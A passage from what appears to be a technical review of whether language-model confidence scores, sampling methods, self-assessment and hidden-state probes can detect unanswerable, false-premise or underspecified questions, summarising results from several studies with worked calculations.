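If confidence were distributed the same way on unanswerable questions as on wrong answers, the second AUROC would be 0.5 and the first would equal the AUROC for correctness. For Llama, that gives 0.42 × 0.84 + 0.58 × 0.5 = 0.64, close to the reported 0.67. The same calculation gives 0.55 to 0.59 for the other four models, whose reported values are 0.54 to 0.64. The models' apparent weak ability to recognize unanswerable questions could therefore come mostly from their higher confidence in correct answers.

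The average scores show the same pattern. After Wagner put confidence on a standard scale, correct answers averaged 0.82 to 1.03 units higher than wrong ones. The gap between wrong answers and answers to unanswerable questions was much smaller, ranging from 0.14 units higher for wrong answers to 0.32 units higher for unanswerable questions. Only the 0.32-unit gap, for Qwen2.5-3B, was clearly different from zero, meaning that model was more confident on questions with no answer than on questions it got wrong.

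A threshold can still be useful on SelfAware. Wrong answers and answers to unanswerable questions should both be withheld, so it does no harm if they score alike. Correct answers need to score higher than both, and on average they did, with a gap of about 0.6 to 1.2 units over unanswerable questions. A strict threshold would therefore withhold many answers to unanswerable questions along with the wrong answers, but it would also withhold a good number of correct ones, because a gap of about one unit leaves a large overlap.

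The formula also implies that a larger model could get a higher answerability score without being better at recognising bad questions. If a model answered 90% of the answerable questions correctly and had the same AUROC for correctness as Llama, its answerability score would be 0.81, even if its confidence on unanswerable questions were no different from its confidence on questions it answered wrongly.

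An earlier study found a similar split in Llama 2. Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, compared likelihood and entropy with a count of hedge words such as "perhaps" and "maybe". In the chat versions of the model, the best probability-based score predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.53 for the hedge count. On SelfAware, the hedge count was better than the probability-based scores at detecting unanswerable questions, and a threshold on it caught about half of them.

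Much of the hidden state's near-perfect score could reflect topic and vocabulary, since the words of the SelfAware questions alone gave an AUROC of 0.87. Even these obvious differences between the two groups of questions barely affected confidence, which makes the confidence result more striking.

### False premises from real users

CREPE is a harder test because a question's wording is a much weaker clue to whether it contains a false presupposition. Wagner sampled 500 questions with false presuppositions and 500 without, and ran the same five models with the same prompt. The table gives each signal's AUROC for telling the two kinds apart.

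| Signal | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Classifier trained on confidence | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Asked whether it can answer correctly | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Asked whether its answer is right | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Asked whether the premise is false | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
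| Words of the question only | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Probe on hidden state | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Difference of average hidden states | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Probe trained on SelfAware | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

Raw confidence scored between 0.49 and 0.58. The test half contained about 250 questions of each kind, so a score within about 0.05 of 0.5 is hard to distinguish from guessing. Only Qwen2.5-14B scored clearly above that range, and its 0.58 was no better than the 0.59 scored by the classifier given only the words. Training a classifier on the confidence figures did not help.

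Asking directly whether a question's premise was sound worked somewhat better in four models, but the answers were strongly biased towards calling it sound. Qwen2.5-7B's average probability that the premise was sound was 0.93 for questions with sound premises and 0.84 for the rest. Qwen2.5-3B called nearly every question sound and scored below chance.

Debatable labels lower the score that any method can reach on CREPE, but they can't explain why confidence was near chance, because the methods based on hidden states reach 0.69 to 0.78 on the same questions and labels. One of these, the difference-of-averages method, scores each question by its position along the line joining the two groups' average hidden states. The hidden-state methods scored much higher on SelfAware, at 0.97 to 0.99, which suggests that the easier dataset had inflated their scores.

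The prompt may have contributed to the failure. Many questions on the forum begin with "why" or "how" and have long answers, but the models had to reply in a few words. An explanation can be shortened in many ways, and the choice of wording could change its likelihood enough to hide a small effect of the premise. Nobody has checked how well confidence predicts correctness on CREPE, because Wagner had no way to mark such answers automatically.

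Because of that gap, the result has two possible explanations. If the models answered 40% of the sound questions correctly, with an AUROC for correctness of 0.8, and if replies to false premises had confidence scores like those of wrong answers, the formula above would give 0.62. The observed values are lower. Either replies to false premises are more confident than ordinary wrong answers, or confidence is not very useful for questions of this kind, whatever the premise. The first explanation would be a bigger problem for confidence-based abstention in general. In both cases, a threshold on these confidence scores would do almost nothing to filter out false premises.

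The result fits the prediction, based on text classifiers, that likelihood would miss a false premise if the question's form and topic stayed the same. CREPE does not test that prediction directly, because its questions don't come in pairs that differ by one detail. It therefore can't show how far confidence falls when a premise changes from true to false.

### Larger and deployed models

All five of Wagner's models are small, and he does not claim that the pattern continues in models with 70 billion or more parameters. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from larger models on underspecified questions. They tested five models, including Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1, and report that uncertainty scores were lower on the underspecified questions that models answered than on questions they got wrong.

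For commercial models, the evidence is less direct. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested the on-device language model that Apple supplies to app developers. Its interface gives no token probabilities, so they used the model's stated confidence, on a scale of 0 to 100. Given 110 questions with false premises, the model answered 69% of them substantively with a stated confidence of at least 80, compared with 7% to 26% for three other models of similar size. Those other models declined or challenged most of the questions, so the questions were not, in general, hard to tell from ordinary ones.

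Apple's model refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable control questions, so it was not just answering cautiously or carelessly at random. Its stated confidence was almost constant. On ordinary factual questions, it averaged 98.8 and separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. A threshold on this score would therefore block almost no answers. This failure concerns confidence stated in words, and the same model's token probabilities might behave differently.

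### Invented countries and obscure ones

In one of his tests, Wagner asked Gemma 2 2B ordinary factual questions about invented countries and well-known real ones, using the same templates for both. The model's confidence separated the two groups well, with an AUROC of 0.90.

Wagner attributes the lower confidence to the model recognising that a name is fictional. The product at the start of this section suggests a simpler explanation that doesn't require such recognition. An invented name isn't associated with any particular capital, so a model that accepts the premise still spreads its probability over many possible answers, which makes the second factor small. In the question about Curie's literature prize, by contrast, the premise is false but her name is still strongly associated with a year.

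The two accounts predict different results when a false premise about an invented thing supplies a ready-made answer. *DecoPrompt* (Xu and Ma, 2024) gives an example that favours the simpler account. When asked who invented the "ZeroGravity Boot", Llama-2-13B replied that no such thing existed, but when told that Alexander Whitley had invented it and asked for more information, it described him as a renowned inventor. The model could recognise the fiction but went along with it once the prompt supplied a name to write about. The paper does not report the confidence of these answers, so the example supports the simpler account only indirectly.

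The invented-country result is also limited evidence about answerability. The test covered only one model, and the answerable questions were all about prominent countries. Low confidence could be a response to unfamiliar names in general, in which case questions about obscure real countries would produce it too.

Another of Wagner's tests doesn't rule that out, although its results appear to contradict the 0.90 on invented countries. The test compared well-known countries with "unknown" ones, and output uncertainty was near chance at detecting the unknown ones. For capitals, the AUROC was 0.55 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.52 for Qwen2.5-3B. Scores for official languages and currencies ranged from 0.42 to 0.55.

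According to an appendix, the "unknown" countries are real but obscure ones, such as the Comoros and Nauru. Wagner chose them in advance by how prominent they were, and counted any answer about them as a failure to abstain, even a true one. A model that correctly names Moroni as the capital of the Comoros with high confidence is behaving well, but the test counts its answer as an error. The near-chance scores show that confidence did not follow Wagner's list of obscure countries, but they provide little evidence about questions with no correct answer. This test and the one with invented countries measure different things, so their results can both be right.

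### Uncertainty among false-premise questions

Two studies from 2024 compared good and bad replies to false-premise questions and found that uncertainty was related to hallucinations. They did not compare false-premise questions with sound ones, so their findings only appear to contradict the results on CREPE.

A confidence score can separate good replies to false-premise questions from bad ones without separating false-premise questions from sound ones. Suppose a model corrects two false premises, with scores of 0.92 and 0.88, and accepts two others, with scores of 0.70 and 0.60. Its answers to four sound questions score 0.95, 0.90, 0.65 and 0.55. Among the false-premise questions, both good replies score higher than both bad ones, so the AUROC is 1.0. When each sound question is paired with each false-premise question, the sound one scores higher in 8 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC for telling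 the two types apart is 0.5. A threshold of 0.75 would block both bad replies, but it would also withhold the answers to two of the four sound questions.

Yuan and colleagues made the comparison within false-premise questions about films, using Llama-2 7B and 13B. They tried three measures of uncertainty: the average negative log-likelihood of the answer, the same quantity averaged over several sampled answers, and a measure that groups the samples by meaning. The last was far better than the others, with an AUROC over 0.9 for the 13B model. They suggest using it to predict hallucinations without an external knowledge base.

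That suggestion doesn't work as it stands, because computing the measure requires knowing which answers are correct. The measure puts all the correct answers in one group and each incorrect answer in a group of its own, so the score already contains part of what it is supposed to predict. Its AUROC of over 0.9 is therefore not surprising. The two measures that need no labels are a fairer test, and they did much worse.

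The finding is still useful in the limited case where a model sometimes corrects false premises and sometimes goes along with them, because its probabilities may contain some information about which it has just done. But many models rarely correct a premise unprompted. In Wagner's tests, for example, Llama-3.1-8B explicitly challenged none of 120 false premises under an ordinary prompt. A score that separates good replies from bad ones is of little use when a model gives hardly any good ones.

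Xu and Ma measured the uncertainty of the prompt instead of the answer, using the logarithm of the prompt's perplexity. Their prompts matched celebrities with books they had not written, or fictitious people with fictitious achievements. The models they tested were more likely to respond as if the falsehood were true when the prompt was less predictable.

DecoPrompt paraphrases a prompt several times and gives the model the most predictable version. This reduced hallucinations on both sets of prompts, but the differences in uncertainty can be tiny. One version of the Alexander Whitley prompt had an uncertainty score of 0.682 and led to a hallucination, while a paraphrase scored 0.673 and led to a correction. Both versions make the same false claim, so such a small gap between them can't provide a threshold for separating false claims from true ones. Predictability also depends heavily on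 style, so a sound question in unusual wording could easily score higher than either.

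## Do sampling, self-assessment or the model's own choice work better?

Sampling, self-assessment and the model's own choice each beat a single likelihood in some tests, but none reliably identifies questions that have no correct answer. Sampling helps when a model's answers vary from run to run. Self-assessment improves as models get larger, at least on questions that have a correct answer. When a model decides whether to answer, the decision depends partly on the same confidence that a threshold would use.

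### Grouping samples by meaning

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning, whatever their wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used it to detect one kind of hallucination. The computation has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a second model.
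3. Rescale the likelihoods of the sampled answers so that they sum to one, and add them up within each group.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups.

If p(C_k) is the total for group k, then:

semantic entropy = −Σ_k p(C_k) log p(C_k)

The earlier question about what causes the seasons shows why the grouping matters. Suppose five samples come out as follows, again with invented likelihoods.

| Sampled answer | Likelihood | Rescaled | Group |
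|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the Sun | 0.288 | 0.399 | Distance |
| Axial tilt | 0.160 | 0.222 | Tilt |
| Earth's axial tilt | 0.120 | 0.166 | Tilt |
| Tilt of Earth's axis | 0.114 | 0.158 | Tilt |
| Earth's tilted axis | 0.040 | 0.055 | Tilt |

The five answers have an entropy of 1.45 when treated separately. After grouping, the tilt group has a probability of 0.601 and the distance group 0.399, and the entropy falls to 0.67. The wrong answer is still the most likely single string, but it is now in the smaller group. A simpler version counts the samples in each group, here four and one, which gives an entropy of 0.50 and doesn't require token probabilities.

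### When every sample repeats the same mistake

If all five samples fall into one group, that group has a probability of 1 and the entropy is 0, the lowest possible value, whether the answer is right or wrong. With the earlier probabilities of 0.88 and 0.91 for "1911", five independent samples would all give that year about 53% of the time for Marie Curie's literature prize and 62% for her chemistry prize. Sampling five times mostly reproduces the confidence the model already had.

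Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one. They excluded errors that a model repeats because its training data contained a misconception. A model that accepts a false premise can make either kind of error. If asked for the capital of an invented country, it will probably name different cities from run to run, which semantic entropy should catch, but it will usually answer the Curie question with the same year.

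Models often repeat the same wrong answer across samples. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that when every sample had the same meaning, the answer was wrong nearly half the time on some datasets. Semantic entropy is always 0 on such questions, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Their alternative averages the tokens' raw logits, which preserves the overall size that the softmax discards. On the same questions, its AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.67 across two models and two datasets.

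That gain is modest, and it may not carry over to false premises. In the "Oliver Trump" example, the false claim raised the top logit, so a reliability score based on logits would have been higher for the false answer than for the true one.

TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, directly tests errors that a model repeats across samples. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy with Qwen2-7B, and 0.55 to 0.60 across four models. The paper's explanation is that models give the misconception with high confidence, so any score computed from the output reflects the answer the model is most likely to give, whether or not it is true. These results agree with the prediction from text classifiers that averaging over samples would not help with repeated errors.

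The result covers only part of the problem with near-distribution questions. TruthfulQA questions look ordinary but have correct answers, so the test is about whether answers are correct, not whether questions can be answered. The right and wrong answers also came from the dataset rather than from the model. Semantic entropy depends only on the question, so if the right and wrong answers to a question received the same score, the test's design explains part of the poor result.

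### Asking the model to check itself

Self-assessment replaces the likelihood of an answer with a judgement about it. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, defined two such scores:

- P(True) is the probability that a proposed answer is correct, according to the model. The prompt shows the question and the answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and the software reads off the probability of "True".
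- P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly. It comes from an extra output that the researchers trained to predict, from the question alone, what share of sampled answers would be right. If 12 of 20 samples are correct, the target is 0.6.

Stated confidence is simpler still, because the model just writes a number, such as 80%, as part of its reply.

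Like the estimate that *CALIBER* elicits before a reasoning chain, P(IK) predicts whether the model will succeed, not whether the question has an answer. The study's tasks (trivia, arithmetic, programming and story completion) all had correct answers, so P(IK)'s training included no defective questions.

Within those limits, the results were encouraging for their time. P(True) improved with model size (the largest model had 52 billion parameters). It was well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples, but less so without them. Models tended to find their own answers plausible, but they judged an answer better after seeing several others they had sampled. P(IK) trained on trivia could also rank arithmetic and programming questions by how likely the model was to solve them, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated on those tasks.

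One result from Kadavath and colleagues was less promising for defective questions. In multiple-choice tests, replacing one of the options with "none of the above" significantly reduced accuracy and calibration.

Later tests found that P(True) works well on ordinary questions and badly on misleading ones. With Qwen2-7B, Cho and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 on three standard benchmarks but 0.64 on TruthfulQA, and 0.48 in a separate comparison. On the false presuppositions in CREPE, asking small models about their own answers or their ability to answer gave 0.54 to 0.66. The check probably does badly because it repeats the original mistake. A model that accepted the false premise about the literature prize when it answered "1911" can accept it again when asked whether "1911" is correct.

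### Letting the model decline

The third option is to offer "I don't know" as a reply and let the model decide when to use it. The model's decision could in principle draw on information that a confidence score lacks. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) investigated what the decision depends on.

Researchers first gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and no way to decline, and recorded the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for declining, which the model chose 56.6% of the time. Its earlier confidence was the best predictor of when it declined, with an effect about ten times as large as those of the question's difficulty, the question's wording or how easily a search could retrieve relevant text. GPT-4o was equally likely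 to answer or decline when its earlier confidence was about 77%.

However, the model was not very selective about which questions it declined. Without the option to decline, it got 637 questions right and 363 wrong. With it, the model got 300 right and 134 wrong. Wrong answers fell by 63%, but right ones fell by 53%, so accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from about 64% to 69%. A fixed threshold on the confidence score might have done much better. The score had an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of questions. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, over 90% of the answers would have been right with a threshold that let through the same number.

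To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's hidden states as it processes a question. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, the vector was the average hidden state on 25 high-confidence questions minus the average on 25 low-confidence ones. Without steering, Gemma declined 28.2% of questions. Subtracting the vector at full strength raised this to 66.5%, and adding it lowered the rate to 7.0%. They estimated that 67% of the effect came from a shift of probability between the real options and the option to decline, and 26% from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

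The steering result is weaker evidence than it looks from these numbers. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best real option and the probability of declining, and Gemma always chose its most probable option. The steering vector therefore includes some of the model's tendency to decline, and a shift in that gap would explain much of the change almost by definition. GPT-4o's results don't have this problem because the researchers measured its confidence in a test with no option to decline.

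If a model's choice to decline depends on its confidence, that choice should be unreliable when confidence is a poor guide to correctness. For example, a model that assigns "1911" a high probability for the literature prize will tend to answer. Kumaran and colleagues did not test this, because every question had a correct option even though the prompt warned that some might not. Confidence left most of the variation in GPT-4o's decisions unexplained, so other signals may contribute.

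A model's choice to decline also depends heavily on the prompt. In another test, the researchers told models to decline whenever their confidence fell below a stated percentage. GPT-4o declined half the time when it was 80% confident and the stated threshold was only about 46%. Gemma rarely declined with the same prompt, and the researchers tried 20 paraphrases before choosing one that worked.

### Offering a reward for "I don't know"

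A prompt can also state what each outcome is worth. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, announce a payoff of α for a correct answer, −β for a wrong one and γ for declining. If p is the chance of being right, answering has a higher expected payoff than declining when:

pα − (1 − p)β > γ, which is the same as p > (β + γ) / (α + β)

Their main prompt sets these at 1, 1 and 0.4, which makes 70% the break-even point. It also asks for a stated confidence and lists five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. The table shows results on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure facts. The last two columns compare I-CALM with a threshold on stated confidence that releases the same share of answers.

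| Model | Coverage | Wrong, plain prompt (nearly all answered) | Wrong, stated-confidence threshold | Wrong, I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.4% | 53.3% | 32.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70.6% | 44.4% | 33.0% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.7% | 68.3% | 57.1% | 51.5% |

I-CALM clearly improves on the plain prompt, but its advantage over a threshold depends on the model. The researchers score how well abstention is targeted by the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. They report an average gain of 28.7% over the best alternative at equal coverage. Most of that gain comes from Llama 3 8B, where the score rose from 0.275 to 0.490, while for GPT-5 mini it fell from 0.482 to 0.444.

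Only allowing models to answer "I don't know" had less predictable effects. It cut GPT-5 mini's coverage to 29% and Llama's to 0.2%. Asking for a confidence estimate seems to prevent some of this drop, since GPT-5 mini's coverage fell to 25% when I-CALM didn't include that request.

Models do not appear to calculate expected payoffs. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 raises the confidence at which answering and declining have equal expected payoffs from 70% to 99.4%. Yet in a version of the prompt without the principles, the error rate among GPT-5 mini's answers stayed at about 42%. When declining earned 40 and a correct answer only 1, the model should always have declined, but it still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right.

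Zong and colleagues restrict their claims to questions with verifiable answers. A reward makes a model more cautious but gives it no new information about whether a question has an answer. The prompt's principles might encourage a model to check a question's premise, but nobody has tested this with I-CALM.

### The same question with a detail removed

Goloburda and colleagues compared likelihood, sampling and stated confidence on underspecified questions. They built 539 triplets from an existing dataset. GPT-5 rewrote the questions, and people checked and corrected them. Each triplet has a question with one answer, a question with several acceptable answers, and an underspecified question. For instance, a question about the first club to win three named football tournaments becomes underspecified when "all three of those tournaments" replaces the names. Five models answered all the questions,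 and the researchers applied 16 uncertainty methods.

They report the prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR. Imagine withholding answers one by one, starting with the most uncertain, and plotting the average quality of those that remain. A good score makes the curve rise quickly. If A is the area under the curve, then:

PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

Withholding answers at random gives a PRR of 0, and a perfect ranking gives 1. If the areas are 0.60 for random withholding, 0.70 for the score being tested and 0.85 for a perfect ranking, the PRR is (0.70 − 0.60)/(0.85 − 0.60) = 0.4. The researchers stop at 75% withheld because a system that withholds more than that has little use. For an underspecified question, only a request for clarification or a refusal counts as correct.

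| Average PRR across five models | One answer | Several valid answers | One answer plus underspecified | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Semantic density, which measures how much of the sampled probability lies close in meaning to the main answer, was the best method only on questions with one answer. Semantic entropy beat plain sequence probability by only about 0.01 in every column, a small gain for the extra computation that sampling requires.

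These scores are still well above zero, so confidence does partly reflect missing details. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 answered 88.5% and 94.8% of the single-answer questions correctly, so when the underspecified questions are mixed in, those questions make up at least 90% of the cases that call for abstention. The published averages and the results for the three smaller models imply that sequence probability scored about 0.45 for these two models on that mixture, considerably better than the near-chance results on CREPE. Phrases such as "that region" may affect confidence in the same way as the names of invented countries, which also point to no particular answer.

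The performance of stated confidence varied more between models than that of any other method. On questions with one answer, its PRR was 0.855 for GPT-4.1 and 0.427 for Llama-3.1-8B. When underspecified questions were mixed in, it was the best method for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.3-70B, so some models' stated confidence can apparently reflect doubt about a question better than their token probabilities do.

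The models' own choices were much worse than any of these scores. GPT-4.1 never asked for clarification on the 539 underspecified questions, and the highest rate was 3.5%, for Llama-3.1-8B. The low rates are partly due to the prompt, which asked for a one-sentence reply containing only the answer. They might be much higher with a prompt that invited questions.

### Opposite errors from ambiguity and multiple answers

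A question with several valid answers makes a model look too uncertain, as happened when researchers asked LLaMA-2 to name a president. If the model gives each of N valid answers a probability of 1/N, its uncertainty is log N. Semantic entropy has the same problem because it groups answers by meaning, so the names of 20 desert animals form 20 groups.

Underspecified questions have the opposite effect. They get low uncertainty scores, which Goloburda and colleagues attribute to the model settling on one interpretation and answering with too much confidence. A single threshold can't correct both errors, because loosening it to let the desert animal answers through also lets through more answers to underspecified questions.

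Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain mathematically why multiple answers cause trouble. Let p be the model's distribution over answers and p* the true one. They measure the model's error as the divergence between the two:

error = Σ_y p*(y) log (p*(y) / p(y))

When a question has a single right answer, the error reduces to −log p(right answer). If the model gives every answer, including the right one, a probability of at most 0.25, the error is at least log 4, or about 1.39. High entropy therefore guarantees a large error, which explains why entropy does well on ordinary trivia.

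The guarantee no longer holds when a question has several right answers. One of their questions asks for an essential component of the fire triangle, and they estimate the true distribution at 0.36 for fuel, 0.35 for heat and 0.29 for oxygen. A model that matches this distribution exactly has an entropy of 1.1 and no error, while a model that assigns the same three probabilities to wrong answers has the same entropy and an enormous error. No score computed from p alone can distinguish them.

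Tests on six models used a statistic that works like AUROC but ranks answers by the size of the error. Semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 on trivia questions with one answer, but only 0.52 to 0.59 and 0.57 to 0.67 on two sets of questions with multiple answers.

The practical problem for abstention is probably smaller than that. Tomov and colleagues estimated the true distributions from how often facts appear in Wikipedia, so a model that always answered "heat" would count as badly wrong even though its answer is acceptable. They also excluded questions that a clarification would settle.

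Their theory can nevertheless be extended to false premises by treating the correction as the only right answer. They prove that when entropy is low, the chance that the error is also low is at least:

1 − L / (−log(1 − γ) × P(low entropy))

L is the model's average error, and γ is the smallest probability the top answer can have when entropy is low. If γ is 0.9, 80% of questions have low entropy and the average error is 0.3, the chance is at least 84%. But a model that corrects a false premise only 4% of the time, as in the earlier Curie example, has an error of −log 0.04, or 3.2, on questions like that one. The formula then gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. Low entropy is therefore reassuring only on the kinds of questions the model usually handles well.

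If one score cannot cover every case, a system could measure ambiguity separately. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) found that errors rose steeply with semantic entropy on unambiguous questions, but hardly at all on ambiguous ones. When they also told an error predictor whether each question was ambiguous, using labels from people or another model, PRR rose by more than ten points for some scores.

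The uncertainty scores could not provide that label. On AmbigQA, a collection of natural questions that often have more than one reading, six scores, including semantic entropy, detected ambiguity with an AUROC of only 0.54 or 0.55 for Llama-3.1-8B. Unlike the questions with "that region", the AmbigQA questions are not obviously missing any information.

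## Do hidden states show answerability that confidence misses?

In most tests so far, a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden states has separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones much better than the output probabilities have. But some of these classifiers respond partly to a question's wording, and one that works on questions with missing information may fail on another kind of unanswerable question. Using the signal to improve a model's behaviour has also proved harder than detecting it.

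### Reading and steering a hidden state

A hidden state is the list of numbers, often several thousand, that a layer of the network computes for one token. Researchers usually use the state at the last token of the prompt, from which the model computes the first token of its answer. The two common methods of reading this state both require labeled questions.

A linear probe gives each number in the hidden state h a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

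p(unanswerable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training finds the weights w and the constant b that best fit the labels. The language model itself doesn't change.

A difference-of-means direction needs no fitting. It is the average hidden state on unanswerable questions minus the average on answerable ones:

v = mean h (unanswerable) − mean h (answerable)

A new question's score is its position along that direction, h · v / |v|. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, which averaged (1, 3) on answerable questions and (4, 7) on unanswerable ones. Then v is (3, 4), with a length of 5, and the two averages score 3 and 8. A question with the state (3, 5) scores 5.8, so a threshold at the midpoint, 5.5, would classify it as unanswerable.

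A high score on held-out questions means that the information is in the hidden state, but the model may not use it. Activation steering, which Kumaran and colleagues applied to Gemma, tests for that by adding a multiple α of the direction:

h′ = h + α v / |v|

If abstention rises when α is positive and falls when it is negative, and random vectors of the same length have no such effect, then the direction influences abstention. It may still not represent answerability, because a vector that made the model more likely to start any reply with "I don't know" would pass the same test.

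### The first evidence

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) looked for answerability in three open models with 11 to 30 billion parameters. Each question came with a passage and counted as unanswerable if the passage did not contain the answer. The questions came from SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions (real Google searches) and MuSiQue (questions that require combining several facts). For the last two, the researchers created unanswerable cases by supplying similar passages that lacked the answer.

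A probe was trained on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions, using the final layer's state at the first generated token. Its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for identifying unanswerable questions was between 75 and 90. The models' own replies scored between 6 and 46 when the prompt did not mention the option of declining.

That contrast exaggerates the gap between the models' hidden states and their replies, because most of the gap disappeared when the prompt mentioned that a question might be unanswerable. With this hint, the score for Flan-UL2's replies rose from 6.8 to 67.3 on MuSiQue, where its probe scored 78.3, and from 46.3 to 92.3 on SQuAD 2.0, slightly above the probe. The hint also lowered F1 on answerable questions by an average of 8.3%.

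As a baseline, Slobodkin and colleagues trained a classifier on the first generated token's embedding, before any layer had processed it. Its F1 was below 50 throughout. This is a weak control for wording, because the embedding represents only that token, not the rest of the question or the passage. Even a count of the question's words would have given the classifier more information. The transfer results are better evidence that the probes detect more than wording. Probes trained on one dataset scored lower on the other two, but still well above this baseline.

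To test whether the model used the information, the researchers erased it with a projection that changes the hidden state as little as possible while preventing a linear classifier from recovering answerability. Flan-UL2's F1 at recognising unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2. The share of answerable questions it answered exactly right fell less, from 87.1% to 82.0%, so the erasure mainly impaired abstention.

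### One direction for four datasets

In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) studied Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B on the same three datasets plus RepLiQA, whose documents do not appear on the web, so a model can't answer from memory. For each dataset, they computed a difference-of-means direction at every layer and at several token positions. They then added each candidate direction to the hidden states of other questions and kept the one that most increased the odds of the word "unanswerable". The best directions came from near the middle of each network.

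On the dataset it came from, a direction did slightly worse than a trained probe. For Llama, its F1 averaged over both classes was 83.7, compared with 86.5 for the probe. But the direction transferred better to the other datasets, where the share of unanswerable questions it caught fell by an average of 7.4%, compared with 30.2% for the probe. This may be because training lets a probe rely on any quirk that happens to separate answerable from unanswerable questions in one dataset.

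Thresholds transferred between datasets less well than rankings did. Llama's classifier, using a direction and threshold from SQuAD 2.0, accepted only 16.4% of MuSiQue's answerable questions. When Lavi and colleagues reset the threshold using labelled MuSiQue questions, the classifier accepted 77.2% of the answerable questions and rejected 76.7% of the unanswerable ones. They reset the threshold only for the direction, which accounts for some of its advantage over the probe in their recalibrated results.

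All four datasets ask whether a passage contains an answer, so the direction might only detect a mismatch between passage and question. Results on questions without a passage suggest it captures something broader, though not much about false premises. After recalibration, directions from the four datasets had an F1 of 71 to 79 on SelfAware, but only 59 to 62 on the false presuppositions in CREPE.

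Steering strongly affected abstention on both kinds of question. At α = 2, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. At α = −2, the rates were 19.4% and 2.0%. The direction therefore controls how readily the models abstain, but adding it does not make them more selective. The researchers had also chosen each direction for its power to produce the word "unanswerable", so its strong effect on abstention is unsurprising.

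### Controls for wording

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tests more strictly whether probes detect answerability or merely wording. It covers six recent open models, the largest with 31 billion parameters, and three reasons to abstain: a maths problem lacks a necessary detail, a passage doesn't contain the answer, or nobody knows the answer. It uses two datasets for each reason.

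Two of the datasets consist of near-identical pairs. SUM pairs each solvable maths problem with a slightly edited version that is unsolvable. This version of MuSiQue includes each question once with the passages it needs and once with one of those passages replaced. A classifier that used only word counts had an AUROC of 0.24 on SUM and 0.48 on MuSiQue, so word counts did not help it identify unanswerable questions. The SUM score is below 0.5 probably because a problem's twin in the training data has nearly the same words but the opposite label. The probes beat this classifier by at least 0.44 on all the maths and passage datasets, which rules out word counts alone as the explanation for their performance.

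On both SelfAware and KUQ, datasets of questions that nobody can answer, however, the word classifier reached 0.94, so a probe's near-perfect score there is weak evidence that it detects answerability. Wagner's controls suggested the same.

Probes transferred well between datasets that shared a ground, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.97 between the two maths sets and 0.77 to 0.90 between the two passage sets. But probes trained on SelfAware scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on SUM. When the researchers removed the part of each hidden state that word counts could predict, transfer from SelfAware to SUM rose above 0.65 in three of the six models, reaching 0.80 in one. In those models, vocabulary seems to have obscured a signal that the two kinds of question share. Kamiński and colleagues leave open whether models represent the grounds separately, because the answer changed with the layer, the datasets and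 the measurement method.

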